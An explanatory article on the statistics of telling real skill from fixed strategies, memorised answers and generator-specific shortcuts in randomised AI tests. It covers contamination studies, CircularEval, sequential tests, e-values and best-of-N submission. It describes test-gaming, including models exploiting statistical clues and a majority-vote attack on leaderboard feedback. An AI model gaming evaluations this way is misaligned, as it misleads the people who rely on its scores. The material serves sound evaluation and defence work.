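# Detecting fixed or memorised strategies in AI systems tested with random questions

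## What does it mean to pass a random test without the skill it measures?

In a random test, chance determines part of what the candidate faces, such as which questions appear, what numbers they contain, or where a game begins. People who evaluate AI systems use random tests because a fixed test becomes less reliable over time. Its questions spread across the web, language models learn from text collected there, and a developer can deliberately tune a system to a known exam. Randomising makes such preparation harder but not impossible, so evaluators still have to ask how likely it is that something other than the skill produced a run of passes.

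A candidate who answers "C" to all twenty questions on a four-option exam, without reading any of them, can expect five marks if the right answers are in random positions. Exam writers don't place answers randomly when they choose the positions themselves. *Guess where*, an analysis of answer positions in multiple-choice tests, found that writers of single questions prefer middle positions to extreme ones by up to 3 or 4 to 1. At 3 to 1, with B and C equally common, answering "C" throughout would earn seven or eight marks on average and would reach a pass mark of seven more often than not.

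An *item* is one question, task or game episode in a test. An *item generator* is a procedure, usually a short program, that produces items at random, and a *seed* is the number that starts it. The same seed gives the same items, so a test whose seed never changes is in effect a fixed exam. The *chance pass rate*, p, is the probability that a given strategy without the skill passes one random item. For example, if a system answers "C" to every four-option question and the correct answers are placed at random, p is 1/4.

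The tester hopes to find *general competence*, the ability to do the task across the whole range the test claims to measure. Inferring this from a score takes two steps. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions, and random sampling helps testers infer the second from the first. Drawing more questions of the same type doesn't help with the next step, from accuracy on those questions to the ability named in the test's title. That step depends on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it intends to measure.

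### Four ways to pass

The simplest way to pass a test without the skill it measures is to give the same answer every time. A program that labels every scan "benign" is right on nine items in ten if nine scans in ten are benign. A set sequence of moves can work in a similar way. If its testers have only one maze, a robot can reach the exit by turning left, walking ten steps and turning right, even with its camera covered. Both are *fixed strategies*, meaning behaviour that is settled in advance and does not depend on the item.

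A *memorised strategy* reproduces stored answers to items, or to close copies of them, met before the test, so its answers depend on the item. For example, a student with the question bank recognises the problem about two trains and writes 240 km from memory. Language models usually acquire stored answers through *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. A *clean model* is one that was not trained on the test items.

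A *generator-specific rule* solves the items that one generator produces but not the wider task, and it needs no stored answers. Suppose a program prints sums and asks whether each is correct, and it makes the false ones by adding one to the true total. A candidate who checks only whether the total should be odd or even will get every item right, including new ones, but will wrongly accept a false sum that is off by ten. Such a rule is a kind of shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

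The odd-or-even trick is invented, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a trained model doing something similar. The model had to solve small logic puzzles by judging whether a statement followed from some facts and if-then rules. The researchers wrote two puzzle generators, each able to produce any puzzle in the space. The first drew facts and rules and then worked out what followed. The second decided which statements were true and then drew rules to fit. BERT, a small language model from the late 2010s, was trained on puzzles from the second generator and scored 99% or better on new puzzles from it. On puzzles from the first generator that needed two steps of reasoning, it scored 53%, about the same as guessing.

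BERT had the capacity to solve the puzzles, since Zhang and colleagues also set its parameters by hand so that it solved them perfectly. They argue that the trained version relied on statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a puzzle (more rules make it likelier that any given statement follows). BERT is old, so we can infer little about current models from this result. But the point about testing doesn't depend on the model. The trained version would have kept scoring near 100% on new puzzles from the training generator, no matter how many it was given.

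### What a tester can randomise

A tester has roughly five things to vary, and each threatens some of these strategies while leaving others alone.

| Randomised feature | Constant answer | Set sequence of moves | Stored answers | Generator-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Little threat | Threat, if layouts really differ | Threat, if most items are new | None |
| Numbers inside an item | Little threat | Threat, if they alter the route | Threat | None |
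| Order of the options | Threat: cuts the score to chance | Not relevant | Threat only to stored letters | None |
| Starting state | Little threat | Threat to a single sequence | Weak: a store can hold one sequence per start | None |
| Noise during play | Little threat | Strong threat | Strong threat to stored moves | None |

Testing a system on new items can settle whether it has the skill. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents grew competent at the first several, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the levels came at random, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing about the game as a whole. But new levels must differ in ways that require the agent to respond to them. *Rogue-Gym* (2019) describes an agent that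 ignored the screen, picked at random between "right" and "right-jump", and still finished about 62% of the stages.

The evidence conflicts on the effect of changing a problem's numbers or wording. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included up to thousands of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained on enough copies scored near the maximum. Their scores fell back to the baseline of practically zero when the problems were reworded, or when the wording was kept and the numbers were changed. These models had at most 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability, so they could rely only on the exact text.

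Larger models seem to keep more of the advantage from a leaked question when it is reworded. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, taught models of 7 and 31 billion parameters the answers to invented programming and database tasks, and the gain persisted both when the tasks were paraphrased and when they were restructured. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, trained ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters on five benchmarks, then tested twenty published or combined ways of altering the questions, including paraphrasing, shuffling the options and adding wrong choices. No alteration resisted contamination significantly better than the unaltered test on every benchmark. A tester who rewords a leaked question should probably assume that some of the advantage remains.

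Shuffling the options shows only whether a candidate is answering by position. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that reordering the choices on the US law-school admission test changed the outcome on only 0.5% to 6.2% of items for frontier models. This is evidence against a preference for "C" or a memorised list of letters. But a model that had memorised the text of the right answer would still choose it after the shuffle.

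In games, the timing of the randomness matters as well as the amount. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that an Atari game with a random starting state is still deterministic after that, so programs that replay remembered moves still do well. When the game repeated the player's previous action at random a quarter of the time throughout play, a replaying program lost most of its score in all five games tested, while agents that reacted to the screen lost far less.

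Every entry in the table's last column is the same because all five changes are made within one generator. To test for a rule that works only on that generator's questions, the tester has to build a second generator for the same task, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### The statistics of a suspicious score

A high score cannot by itself show that a candidate saw the exam paper in advance, since good candidates score high too. Suppose the examiner of the twenty-question exam expects a leak. She writes twenty questions that have no right answer and, for each, picks one of the four letters at random as the official answer. A candidate who has not seen the answer key matches each letter with probability 1/4, whether he guesses, writes "C" throughout or knows the subject well. A candidate who has seen the key will tend to match more.

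The arithmetic requires *independent draws*, meaning that knowing the answer letter for one question doesn't help predict the letter for another. Bar-Hillel and Attali, in *Seek whence*, showed that the makers of the SAT, the US college-admission test, broke this condition by balancing the answer letters within each subtest instead of randomising them. A candidate sure of most answers could then guess the letters that had come up least and gain as much as 16 points. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying*, conclude that a randomised key is better than a balanced one.

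The *null hypothesis* is the dull explanation that the examiner tries to rule out, here that the candidate never saw the key. Say he matches ten letters of the twenty. If the null hypothesis holds, ten or more matches occur with probability 0.014. That number is the *p-value*: the probability, worked out as though the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is not the chance pass rate p, despite the letter.)

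The figure 0.014 is the chance that an innocent candidate gets at least ten matches, not the chance that a candidate with ten matches is innocent. The American Statistical Association has warned against confusing the two, in principles that appear in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). Suppose 1,000 people sit the exam, and ten of them have seen the key, remember five letters each and guess the rest. About 14 of the 990 innocent candidates will reach ten matches by luck, along with about three of the ten who saw the key. Most of the people with a p-value of 0.014 or lower will therefore have done nothing wrong.

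To judge many candidates by one rule, the examiner sets a threshold in advance, say nine matches, and flags everyone who reaches it. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the rule flags an innocent candidate or, in AI testing, a clean model. Here it is 4.1%. *Power* is the probability that the rule flags a candidate who did memorise, and it is 54% for one who remembers five letters. Raising the threshold to ten lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.4%, but it also lowers power to 31%. Adding questions improves both. With eighty questions, a threshold of 28 and a candidate who remembers the same quarter of the key, the false-alarm rate is 3% and power is 99%.

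Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the same two quantities, power and false-alarm rate, on language models whose training history they knew. Their method flags a model that does much better on the original wording of questions than on a paraphrase. It flagged between 62% and 75% of the models in each of four groups that had trained on the original test questions, and neither of two control models that had trained only on legitimate practice material. Two controls are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still flag neither control a quarter of the time. Power also depends on what the model memorised. The method flagged none of the eight models that had trained on the paraphrase instead.

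### Seeing the test and overstating the skill

All of this concerns whether a candidate saw the test. People who rely on a score usually care instead about whether it overstates the skill, and either can be true without the other.

Singh's experiment combines the two under controlled conditions, and it resembles the exam with unanswerable questions. Each task showed four choices and withheld the private fact that made one of them right. One copy of a model was trained on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy on those for the other half, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed copy to compare. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Correct answers were spread evenly across the four positions, so always choosing the same position could not have produced the gain. The gain was modest given that training repeated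 each record 32 times. The best exposed copy got only 36% right, compared with 25% by chance.

A model can also see test questions in training without any measurable effect on its score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training text of small models and compared accuracy on those with accuracy on questions they had held back. Twelve copies of each question gave a 124-million-parameter model an 18-point advantage. When the same model trained on seven and a half times as much text, the advantage was too small to measure, because learning from new text gradually overwrites the old. They report that the effect of even 144 copies can fade completely. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a follow-up, confirms the fading but finds a statistically significant effect still present at 144 copies, so complete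 fading is better supported for light exposure than for heavy.

A score can also overstate a model's skill when the model never saw the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models and found that those from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing, by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they gave every model the same extra training on tasks of the relevant type, the gaps shrank to about half a point. The newer models seem to have scored higher mostly because they had already had more training on that type of task.

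Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have a good argument that memorised questions don't explain the newer models' advantage. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no advantage when scored by which ending they gave the highest probability, but they did when the same questions came as lettered multiple choice. Memorisation should have helped in both formats. Whether such practice makes a score overstate a skill depends on what the reader takes the score to mean. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but someone who read the 7 points on MMLU as extra knowledge would be mistaken.

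## How long can a fixed strategy keep passing by chance?

A program that labels every scan "benign" will eventually mislabel one. How soon depends on its chance pass rate, p, the probability that it passes a single item by chance. If nine scans in ten are benign and the items are independent, the program passes the first two with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the first three with probability 0.73 and the first twenty with probability 0.12. In general, a fixed strategy passes n independent items in a row with probability pⁿ.

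Let R be the average number of passes before a fixed strategy first fails. With probability 1 − p the strategy fails the first item, and the run has length zero. With probability p it passes, and the expected number of further passes is again R. So R = p(1 + R), which gives R = p/(1 − p). For the scan program, this average is nine passes. Individual runs vary widely. Just over half end after six passes or fewer, and about one in eight reaches twenty. A long run doesn't make failure on the next scan more likely, so a program that has just passed nine scans will still pass nine more on average.

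The tester usually starts by choosing a tolerance δ (delta), the highest probability of a lucky pass that she will accept. She needs pⁿ to be at most δ so, taking logarithms, she needs at least ln(1/δ)/ln(1/p) items, rounded up.

| Chance pass rate p | Average run before a failure | Items needed for δ = 5% | Items needed for δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
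| 0.9 | 9 | 29 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 299 | 1,375 |

A stricter tolerance is cheap. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of items. A high p is expensive, because when p is close to 1 the number of items grows in inverse proportion to the strategy's failure rate, 1 − p. So a tester often gains more by making each item harder to pass by luck than by adding items. If the answer to each item is a whole number and a thousand values are equally likely, two items bring a constant answer down to one chance in a million. (These figures are for a single attempt, and a developer who can make many attempts has a better chance that one of them succeeds.)

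### The generator's most common answer

To use the formula, the tester needs p for the best strategy she wants to rule out. This is easy to find for a constant answer. Always answering "benign" passes as often as the generator produces a benign scan, so the best constant answer is the most common correct answer, and its p is that answer's frequency.

A candidate who never looks at the items can't improve his chances by switching between letters instead of always giving the one that is most often correct. If he follows a set sequence, his chance on each independent item is how often the letter he gives there is correct. If he picks letters at random, his chance is an average of those frequencies. In both cases, his chance can't exceed the frequency of the most common answer. A candidate who has memorised some of the answers can do better, by an amount that depends on how many of the items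 they cover.

Cryptographers face the same problem when they ask how easily an attacker could guess a secret number. They measure this with *min-entropy*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely outcome, and NIST's SP 800-90 standards use it to measure the unpredictability of random number generators. Min-entropy is 2 bits for four equally common answer letters but only 0.15 bits for the scans. It adds up over independent items, and a chance of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, so the tester needs ten items at 2 bits each or 132 at 0.15.

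The better-known Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, can mislead a tester here. Suppose a generator of arithmetic problems produces the answer 0 half the time and otherwise one of 1,024 other numbers, each equally likely. The Shannon entropy of the answers is 6 bits, the same as for a fair choice among 64 answers. But a program that always prints 0 passes half the items, not one in 64. The min-entropy is 1 bit, which correctly gives a pass rate of one half.

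A strategy that uses a simple feature of the question may do better than any constant answer. Suppose half the questions in a yes-or-no test contain the word "not", and the right answer is "no" for 90% of those and "yes" for 90% of the rest. "Yes" and "no" are equally common overall, so a constant answer is right with probability p = 0.5 and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right on all twenty questions. A program that answers "no" whenever it finds the word "not", and "yes" otherwise, has p = 0.9 and a 12% chance of getting all twenty right. The number of rules in Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles was a clue of this kind.

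Min-entropy extends to this case. The tester finds how often the most common answer occurs for each value of the clue, then averages those frequencies over the clues. *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015) shows that the min-entropy given the clue is the negative logarithm of that average. The hard part is thinking of the clue. A tester who overlooks it and only counts answers will find "yes" and "no" equally often and conclude that p is 0.5. In *Heuristic and Mathematical Models*, a set of slides on random number generators, Kelsey defines the relevant probability as conditional on everything the attacker knows. He warns that statistical tests alone are not strong evidence for an entropy estimate, and asks for a model of the process that produces the outputs. Testers can provide one more easily than most engineers, since an item generator is usually a short program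 that they can read.

### Pass marks below 100%

Most tests allow some errors, which makes a guesser much more likely to pass. If a test has n questions and a pass mark of k, the chance of passing is a *binomial tail*, the sum of the probabilities of getting exactly k, k + 1, and so on up to n answers right. The probability of exactly j right answers is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where p is the chance of guessing one question right and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j questions are right. On twenty four-option questions with a pass mark of ten, the chance of passing is 1.4%, as in the examiner's search for a leaked key. With a pass mark of twenty, it would be about one in a trillion.

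A computer can easily calculate the sum, but the sum doesn't show how fast the chance of passing falls as the test gets longer. The *Chernoff bound* does. To derive it, we use a number that starts at 1 and triples with each right answer. Each question triples the number with probability 1/4 and leaves it unchanged with probability 3/4, which multiplies it by 1.5 on average. After twenty questions, its average is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. If the guesser reaches the pass mark of ten, the number is at least 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The number is never negative, so if it reached 59,049 with probability greater than 3,325/59,049, its average would exceed 3,325. This argument is called *Markov's inequality*, and it shows that the chance of passing is at most about 5.6%.

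Tripling gives the tightest bound for this pass mark. In general, the best multiplier gives a bound of e⁻ⁿᴰ, where D = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)), n is the number of questions, p is the chance of guessing each one correctly, and a is the pass mark as a fraction of the questions. Here D is 0.144, so with a pass mark of half, 97 questions are enough to limit a guesser's chance of passing to one in a million, compared with ten when every answer had to be right. The bound is loose, at 5.6% against a true 1.4%, but it never understates the guesser's chance of passing.

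A longer test makes a fixed strategy less likely to pass only if the pass mark is above p, the strategy's expected score. If the pass mark is lower, a longer test makes the strategy more likely to pass. With a pass mark of 80%, the program that labels every scan "benign" passes a test of twenty scans 96% of the time and one of a hundred scans 99.9% of the time. The tester therefore has to set the pass mark above the expected score of the best strategy that doesn't use the skill.

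### When items are not independent

Both pⁿ and the binomial tail assume independent items. Suppose a maze generator picks left or right at random at the start of each session and puts every exit in that session on that side. A robot that always turns left passes every maze in half of all sessions and none in the other half. Its p, averaged over sessions, is 0.5, so pⁿ gives it about one chance in a million of passing twenty mazes in a row. Its real chance of doing so in one session is one in two, and stays the same however many mazes the session contains.

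If the robot's pass rate in a particular session is P, its chance of passing n mazes in that session is Pⁿ, and its overall chance is the average of Pⁿ over all sessions. The formula instead averages P first and then raises the result to the power n, which gives too small a number for two or more mazes whenever P varies between sessions. The variation needn't be extreme. If P is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its average is still 0.5, but the chance of passing twenty mazes in a row is 1 in 21.

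In this example, starting a new session for every maze makes the items independent again. Some kinds of dependence instead make a fixed strategy less likely to pass by chance. If an exam writer makes each of four letters the correct answer to exactly five of twenty questions, a candidate who writes "C" throughout always scores five.

When a test has many items from each template or source, statisticians usually correct for dependence with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of items in a group and r is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of independent items that would carry the same information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through examples for safety tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number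 of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a thousand prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into pⁿ gives only a rough approximation. In the example where P can be anything from 0 to 1, the correlation is 1/3, so twenty mazes count as 2.7 independent ones. Raising 0.5 to the power 2.7 gives 15%, about three times the true figure of 1 in 21. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the pass rate vary between groups and averages over the variation. With either method, clustering raises the chance of passing every maze.

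Several answers to the same question are also dependent. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and, for four of the prompts, judged a response more harmful than a standard refusal. On one of those four, the model misbehaved in about half of its responses, far more often than on the typical prompt, so the 1,640 responses were not independent trials.

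This matters more in some tests than in others. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice, builds its questions from written rules, with about 45 questions to a rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation between questions from the same rule was 0.90, so the design effect was about 40 and the whole benchmark carried as much information as about 130 independent questions. A model that could answer one question from a rule could usually answer the others, as one would expect whether it understood the rule or had found a trick for it.

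The correlation is often much smaller. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test, by subject, and measured the correlation in the difference between two models' results. For the typical pair of closely ranked models it was 0.001. But the groups averaged 859 questions, so even this correlation raised the design effect to 1.9. For one pair the design effect was 31.5, because most of the gap between the two models came from particular subjects. Before correcting for this, 432 questions seemed enough to tell the two models apart, but the corrected number was 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

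Testers can't always measure the correlation from the test itself. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and that a benchmark may draw on only two to ten sources. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) tries to address this by inferring the groups from how similarly the prompts are worded, and finds dependence in widely used benchmarks. A tester who writes the generator can avoid much of the problem by drawing every feature afresh for each item.

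### Asking the same question more than once

Dependence can also be useful when the tester designs it. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a test of models that read both images and text, introduced a rule called CircularEval. The model answers each question as many times as there are options, and the options move round by one place each time, so the right answer appears once under every letter. The model earns the point only if it chooses the right answer every time.

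A model that always answers "C" never earns a point under this rule, since "C" is right in only one of the rotations. A model that picks a letter at random each time passes a four-option question with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. Neither result depends on where the exam writer put the right answers, so the rule also removes the advantage that a constant answer gets from writers' preference for middle positions.

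Some early models scored much lower under CircularEval. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% when it answered each question once to 2.6%, so nearly all of its success seems to have come from guessing or from a preference for certain letters. GPT-4v, one of the best models at the time, fell 10.8 points to 74.3%. Occasional slips could cause a fall of that size without any guessing. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time, independently on each asking, will pass all four rotations only 81% of the time.

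The figure of one in 256 applies only to a model that guesses afresh each time. A model that always chooses the longest option will choose the same text in every rotation, so if the longest option is right a quarter of the time, the model still passes a quarter of the questions. Over twelve answers, its chance of a perfect score is 1 in 64 if the test uses three questions in four rotations each, but 1 in 17 million if it uses twelve separate questions. Rotation is a good defence against strategies based on position, but new questions work against strategies based on either position or text.

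Liu and colleagues also gave the questions to GPT-4 without the images, and it scored 2.9%. They had already used text-only models to find questions that didn't need the image, and had removed the unsuitable ones, which makes this a weaker check. The score is above 1 in 256, but some questions had only two or three options, and a random guesser passes a two-option question one time in four under this rule.

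The rule becomes harder to pass as the number of options grows. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of comic-book understanding with up to seven options, therefore adds a more lenient score for questions with more than four options, which gives the model the point if it chose the right answer more often than any other across the rotations. A model that always picks the same letter still fails, because it chooses each option once. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that models ranked in broadly the same order with and without the strict rule, and concluded that asking each question once is enough to compare them. That is reasonable for ranking models with similar habits, but it doesn't show whether a particular score came from guessing. Researchers were still using the strict rule in November 2026, for example in *Learning from Another Angle* (2026).

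A related method uses pairs of inputs that call for different replies. Suppose a tester shows a system a red card and a green card, and the system can't tell them apart. If its behaviour is fixed, it gives the same reply to both and gets at least one wrong. If it replies at random, it may get both right by chance. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved a limit on how often this can happen.

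Let a be the probability that the system's reply is acceptable for the red card, and b the probability that it is acceptable for the green one. Because the system can't tell the cards apart, it draws its replies to both from the same distribution. No reply is acceptable for both cards, so a + b is at most 1. The chance of getting both right is a × b, which is at most a(1 − a), and so at most 1/4. It reaches 1/4 only if the system says "red" half the time and "green" the other half. If the tester shows each card m times and the system draws every reply independently, the chance of getting all 2m right is at most 4⁻ᵐ, which is below one in a million when m is 10.

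This is the same figure as for twenty items at p = 0.5, but the tester doesn't need to estimate p to get it. The limit holds for any way of guessing that treats the two cards alike, as long as the replies are independent. A system that could remember its earlier replies and learn whether they were right could improve its score in other ways, although these would not help it tell the cards apart.

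### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

So far the tester has fixed the number of items in advance. This often wastes effort, because a hopeless candidate may fail the first five items and the tester must still give the rest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses after every item and stops when the results favour one strongly enough over the other.

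Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a guesser, who passes 25% of items, from a skilled candidate, who passes 90%. She keeps a likelihood ratio that starts at 1. A pass is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 times as likely from the skilled candidate as from the guesser, so she multiplies the ratio by 3.6 after each pass. By the same reasoning, she multiplies it by 0.1/0.75 = 0.133 after each failure. If she accepts a 1% chance of error in each direction, Wald's thresholds are 99 and 1/99. She declares the candidate skilled if the ratio reaches 99, declares him a guesser if it falls to 1/99, and otherwise gives him another item.

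Four straight passes are enough to decide, because the ratio is 47 after three and 168 after four. Three straight failures are also enough, since they bring it to 0.002. Mixed results take longer. A candidate who passes three items and then fails one has a ratio of 6.2 and needs three more passes in a row. On average, a skilled candidate will need between five and six items, and a guesser between four and five. The shortest fixed-length test that wrongly passes fewer than 1% of guessers and wrongly fails fewer than 1% of skilled candidates has nine items and a pass mark of six.

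The savings are smaller in harder problems, but still worthwhile. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compared ways of deciding which of two robot control programs is better and found that sequential methods needed 25% to 35% fewer trials, a saving of about 500 to 700 simulations.

Wald's thresholds are approximate, because the ratio moves in jumps and usually passes a threshold without landing on it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that the thresholds limit only the sum of the two error rates, so one of them may be higher than the tester intended. In the example, both rates are about half a percent. To limit each rate separately, a tester can use 1/α and β as the thresholds, where α is the acceptable chance of calling a guesser skilled and β is the acceptable chance of calling a skilled system a guesser.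 In the example, these thresholds are 100 and 0.01, and the same four passes or three failures still decide the test.

A tester who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every item, and stops once it falls below 0.05, risks mistaking luck for skill at each check. If she is willing to continue indefinitely, she will eventually declare every guesser skilled. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer labelled answers, addresses the same problem in confidence intervals, which can become invalid when testers keep updating them and use them to decide when to stop.

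The solution in *CELEUS* uses *e-values*, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains as winnings in a betting game against the null hypothesis. A tester starts with one dollar and bets that the candidate isn't guessing. Each pass multiplies her money by 3.6 and each failure multiplies it by 0.133, as in Wald's test. If the candidate is guessing, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 3.6 + 0.75 × 0.133 = 1, so she can't expect to make money. Her money at any moment is an e-value, which is any quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

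*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets out the theorem that no rule for when to stop can make such a game favourable. Suppose the tester plans to stop when she has 100 dollars. Her average winnings against a guesser are still at most one dollar, so she can't reach 100 more than one time in a hundred. This is *Ville's inequality*, which extends the token argument behind the Chernoff bound to every moment of the test at once. She can check her winnings after each item, stop early, or carry on after a disappointing start, and the chance of ever calling a guesser skilled is still at most 1%. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), betting in this way is the same as running Wald's test without its lower threshold. Without that threshold, the tester can never conclude that a candidate is guessing.

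The guarantee is slightly stricter than necessary. Four passes leave the tester with 168 dollars when she needs only 100, and the extra money has no use. Fischer and Ramdas show how to cap the winnings at the threshold and raise the earlier bets to compensate. The modified test keeps the guarantee and never stops later than the original.

E-values also don't require the items to be fully independent. The game stays fair as long as a guesser's chance on the next item is at most 25% *given the results so far*, even if the items are related in other ways. The mazes that keep their exits on one side all session still break this condition. After one success, the robot that always turns left is certain to pass every later maze, so the tester's money grows without limit.

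She must also choose the right null hypothesis. The scan program passes 90% of items, so a test of 0.25 against 0.9 will classify it as skilled more than 99% of the time. To rule it out, she has to set the null hypothesis at 0.9 and the alternative higher. With an alternative of 0.99 and the same 1% errors, a candidate needs 49 straight passes instead of four.

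## What happens when a developer can try many times?

One guesser has a 1.4% chance of reaching ten marks on the twenty-question exam, but if fifty people guess independently, there is about an even chance that at least one will. A developer who submits fifty versions of a system and announces only the best result has the same advantage, even if no version has any skill.

The *union bound* limits this advantage. The probability that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. So if each of N tries has a chance δ of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one lucky pass is at most Nδ. For the fifty guessers this gives 69%, which overestimates the true chance, but the bound is accurate when Nδ is small. It also holds when the tries are related, for example because all fifty versions are tested on the same questions.

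A tester who knows N can therefore divide her tolerance by it. This takes little extra testing. On yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of 100%, she needs thirty items to hold a developer with a thousand tries to a one-in-a-million chance of passing by guessing, only ten more than for a developer with one try. In the betting test, she would wait until she had 100,000 dollars instead of 100, which takes nine straight passes instead of four. Learning N is harder, because a developer may not disclose how many versions it tried.

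The same problem affects scores. Suppose N guessers each answer n yes-or-no questions, and fair coin flips decided the right answers. Each guesser's expected score is 1/2, but the expected best score can be up to √(ln N / (2n)) higher. To derive this limit, let S be one guesser's score minus 1/2. For any positive number λ (lambda), the average of e^(λS) is at most e^(λ²/(8n)). The largest of N such numbers can't exceed their sum, so its average is at most N × e^(λ²/(8n)). Because the exponential function curves upwards, taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest S averages at most (ln N)/λ + λ/(8n). This is smallest when λ = √(8n ln N), which gives the formula.

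With 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 100 guessers, the best guesser scores about 54% on average, and the upper limit on that average is 54.8%. A developer submitting random answers would need about seven billion tries to score 60%. Small tests are much easier to beat this way. If a developer tries ten prompts on fifty yes-or-no questions and keeps the best, its score should be compared with about 61%, the expected best score of ten guessers, rather than 50%.

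### Using the scores as clues

These limits assume that the developer chooses all the submissions without looking at earlier scores. Suppose the tester reports a score after each submission and uses the same 1,000 questions every time. A developer who knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets. Whenever a sheet scores below 50%, he changes every yes to no and every no to yes, so a sheet with 490 right answers becomes one with 510. He then takes a majority vote of the 100 sheets on each question and submits the result. This final sheet has an expected score of about 60%, although he would still be expected to get only 50% on new questions.

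The number of right answers on a random sheet typically differs from 500 by about 12.6. After the inversions, every sheet has at least 500 right, and the average is 512.6, so each sheet has the right answer to any one question with probability 0.5126. Over 100 sheets, the right answer leads by 2.5 votes on average. That lead varies by chance by about ten votes either way, so the right answer wins about 60% of the time. In general, the gain over 50% is about √(k/n)/π, where k is the number of submissions, as long as k is much smaller than n. With 400 submissions, the majority vote gets about 69% of questions right, while the expected score of the best of 400 random sheets is at most 55.5%.

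Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them. This lowers the result from 60% to about 57%, but the gain still grows as √(k/n). They point out that the attack still works when the scores contain errors of up to 1/√n, or about three percentage points here. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which would give no protection on any test with fewer than ten billion labels. Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

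The union bound covers the 100 random sheets, which the developer wrote without knowing the answers, but not the final sheet, which he built from their scores. He learned one yes-or-no fact about each random sheet, and the final sheet depends on those 100 facts. They have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so the final sheet is in effect a choice among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. With N = 2¹⁰⁰, the best-of-N formula limits the expected score to 69%, however he combines the facts.

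Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a general result in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything the developer has learned from the test fits in k bits, that feedback can raise the probability of a misleading result by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A tester can therefore protect a test by releasing less information about it.

Repeated attempts can inflate a score most when the questions are yes-or-no. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that with m possible answers the worst-case gain from repeated attempts shrinks by a factor of roughly √m, as long as there are far fewer submissions than questions. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question but eliminates only one option out of a thousand.

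### Publishing only improvements

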